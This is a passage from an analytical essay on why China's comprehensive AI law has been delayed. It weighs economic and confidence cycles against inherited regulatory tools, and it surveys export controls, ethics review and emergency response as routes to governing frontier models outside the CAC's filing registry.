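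There is no public evidence that any of these groups delayed the law, and motives alone don't prove that they did. Meanwhile, other rules keep accumulating while the comprehensive law is pending. Legislators added a clause on AI when they amended the Cybersecurity Law in 2025. The Supreme People's Court's opinion of September 2026 filled in some of the rules on liability. Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University told China Central Television that the opinion lets open-source developers escape liability, partly because they cannot control what others do with their models. Hangzhou has drafted a local regulation with a chapter on open source that includes graded security assessments, according to the city newspaper *每日商报*. The magazine Outlook describes such local laws as scouting the way for national rules on AI safety.

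Each added rule makes a comprehensive national law less urgent and is one more rule that such a law has to fit. Wang and colleagues think local AI regulations mostly repeat existing provisions, so city rules may add little to this effect.

### Economic cycles as a rival explanation

The Carnegie Endowment's 2025 paper argues that the Chinese Communist Party tightens control over AI when it feels technologically strong and loosens it when it feels weak and needs growth. This explanation makes little reference to inherited rules.

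| Period | Confidence in Chinese AI | Economy | Rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Steady growth of about 6.5% | Very few |
| 2020 to late 2022 | High | Growth of 8.4% in 2021 | Recommendation and deep synthesis rules; talk of an AI law |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Shaken by ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022; youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023 | Generative AI measures softened; AI law delayed |
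| From early 2025 | Restored by DeepSeek | Weak | Labelling measures; direction uncertain |

Concern about the economy explains the delay to China's comprehensive AI law better than path dependence does. When the law slipped in 2024, the CAC's registry was still too new for anyone to depend on it much, and the economy was plainly a bigger worry. Economic concern also explains why the final generative AI measures were milder than the draft, and it would have put the same pressure on a country with no registry.

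The theory does not fit the timeline perfectly. The State Council put the AI law on its plan in June 2023, when youth unemployment peaked and the theory would predict restraint. A lag between changes in mood and formal planning could explain this, since talk of a law began in the confident years. The first period also fits poorly, because rules were still light even though growth was healthy, which suggests that confidence matters more than the economy. Four periods are very few for testing two causes.

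Events since 2025 cannot settle the matter, because the two causes now point in opposite directions, with confidence favouring control and economic weakness favouring growth. In July 2026 an NDRC spokesman promised faster work on an AI law while celebrating Chinese models with a trillion parameters and ten billion downloads, TMTPost reported. At the same press conference, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal, officials said that AI industries were growing by more than 30% but that the wider economy still faced difficulties. The promise of a law about "healthy development" is compatible with both control and growth.

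Events abroad may be a third cause. Procuratorate Daily opens its article on the law with OpenAI's decision in August 2026 to slow the scaling of its models because of rising risks. Carnegie also suggests a reason for the earlier loosening that is unrelated to growth. Officials may have decided that chatbots were less dangerous than they had feared, because a chatbot's forbidden answer reaches one person while a viral post reaches millions.

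The cycle does not explain the form of the rules. The registry began in a period of tightening, survived a period of loosening and was still the first step for a chatbot in 2026. The CAC delayed acceptance of filings when it wanted to be strict and created app registration when it wanted to be lenient. Carnegie's paper itself says that later rules adapted the registry from the strict years. Economic conditions and political confidence seem to determine when and how strictly China regulates, and the inherited tools largely determine the form its rules take.

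The two explanations also reinforce each other. Postponing the AI law had few drawbacks because the CAC could already register and test chatbots without it. Without existing rules in 2024, postponement would have left chatbots unregulated, which the government is unlikely to have accepted.

### Routes around the registry

Several Chinese measures could affect frontier AI without passing through the registry at all.

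| Route | Older foundation | What starts it | Unreleased models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Export controls | Foreign trade law | A transfer of technology abroad | Covered if someone transfers them |
| Ethics review | Rules on research ethics | A research project of a listed kind | Covered |
| Emergency response | Disaster law | A warning or an incident | Covered in principle |

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In August 2020, during the American attempt to force a sale of TikTok, the government added technology for personalised recommendation, along with some speech and language technology. So the state controlled exports of recommendation algorithms before it had a registry for them. The controls apply when technology is transferred abroad, whether or not the Chinese public can use it.

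But these controls are meant to keep valuable technology at home, and a licence officer learns little from them about whether a model is dangerous. The 2020 entries also predate large language models, so officials would have to decide how far they cover a model's weights. Open weights are again the hard case, because a government that boasts of ten billion downloads is unlikely to demand a licence for each release. Controls on people seem to be stricter. Carnegie mentions reports that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports because they might know state secrets.

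The ethics rules of April 2026, under which committees review projects before they start, grew out of research ethics, but ethics regulation also uses the old trigger. The general ethics measures of 2023 list high-risk research that needs a second review by outside experts, including the development of algorithms with the capacity for "social mobilization" and for guiding public consciousness. The CAC wrote the phrase "social mobilization" for news sites in 2017, and it now also helps determine which research projects need a second review. The same list includes a newer category, highly autonomous decision systems in settings with risks to safety or health, which suits frontier AI much better.

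Emergency response is the least developed route. China passed its Emergency Response Law in 2007, after the SARS epidemic exposed how slowly local officials reported trouble. The system's four phases are prevention, warning, response and recovery. In February 2025 the government's national emergency plan named AI safety among the risks it covers, alongside epidemics and cyberattacks. Carnegie counts technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response among the safety measures China has pursued more concretely since then. The Standing Committee amended the Emergency Response Law in November 2026, though Xinhua's report does not connect the change with AI.

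If a model escaped from a Chinese laboratory and began attacking hospitals, this system would have clear advantages over the filing rules. Local governments already have to report upward quickly, officials already grade incidents by severity, and the system would apply whether or not the model had public-opinion properties.

The weakness is in the first two phases. River gauges can warn of floods and hospital reports can warn of epidemics, but a laboratory's model may show no outward sign of danger until it does something harmful. Some researchers have proposed filling this gap with safety policies like those American developers publish, in which a company tests for dangerous abilities and commits in advance to precautions for each level of ability. The emergency system would then have test results to use, but it would also need people able to run the tests, and in China most of them still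 work in voluntary programmes outside the CAC.
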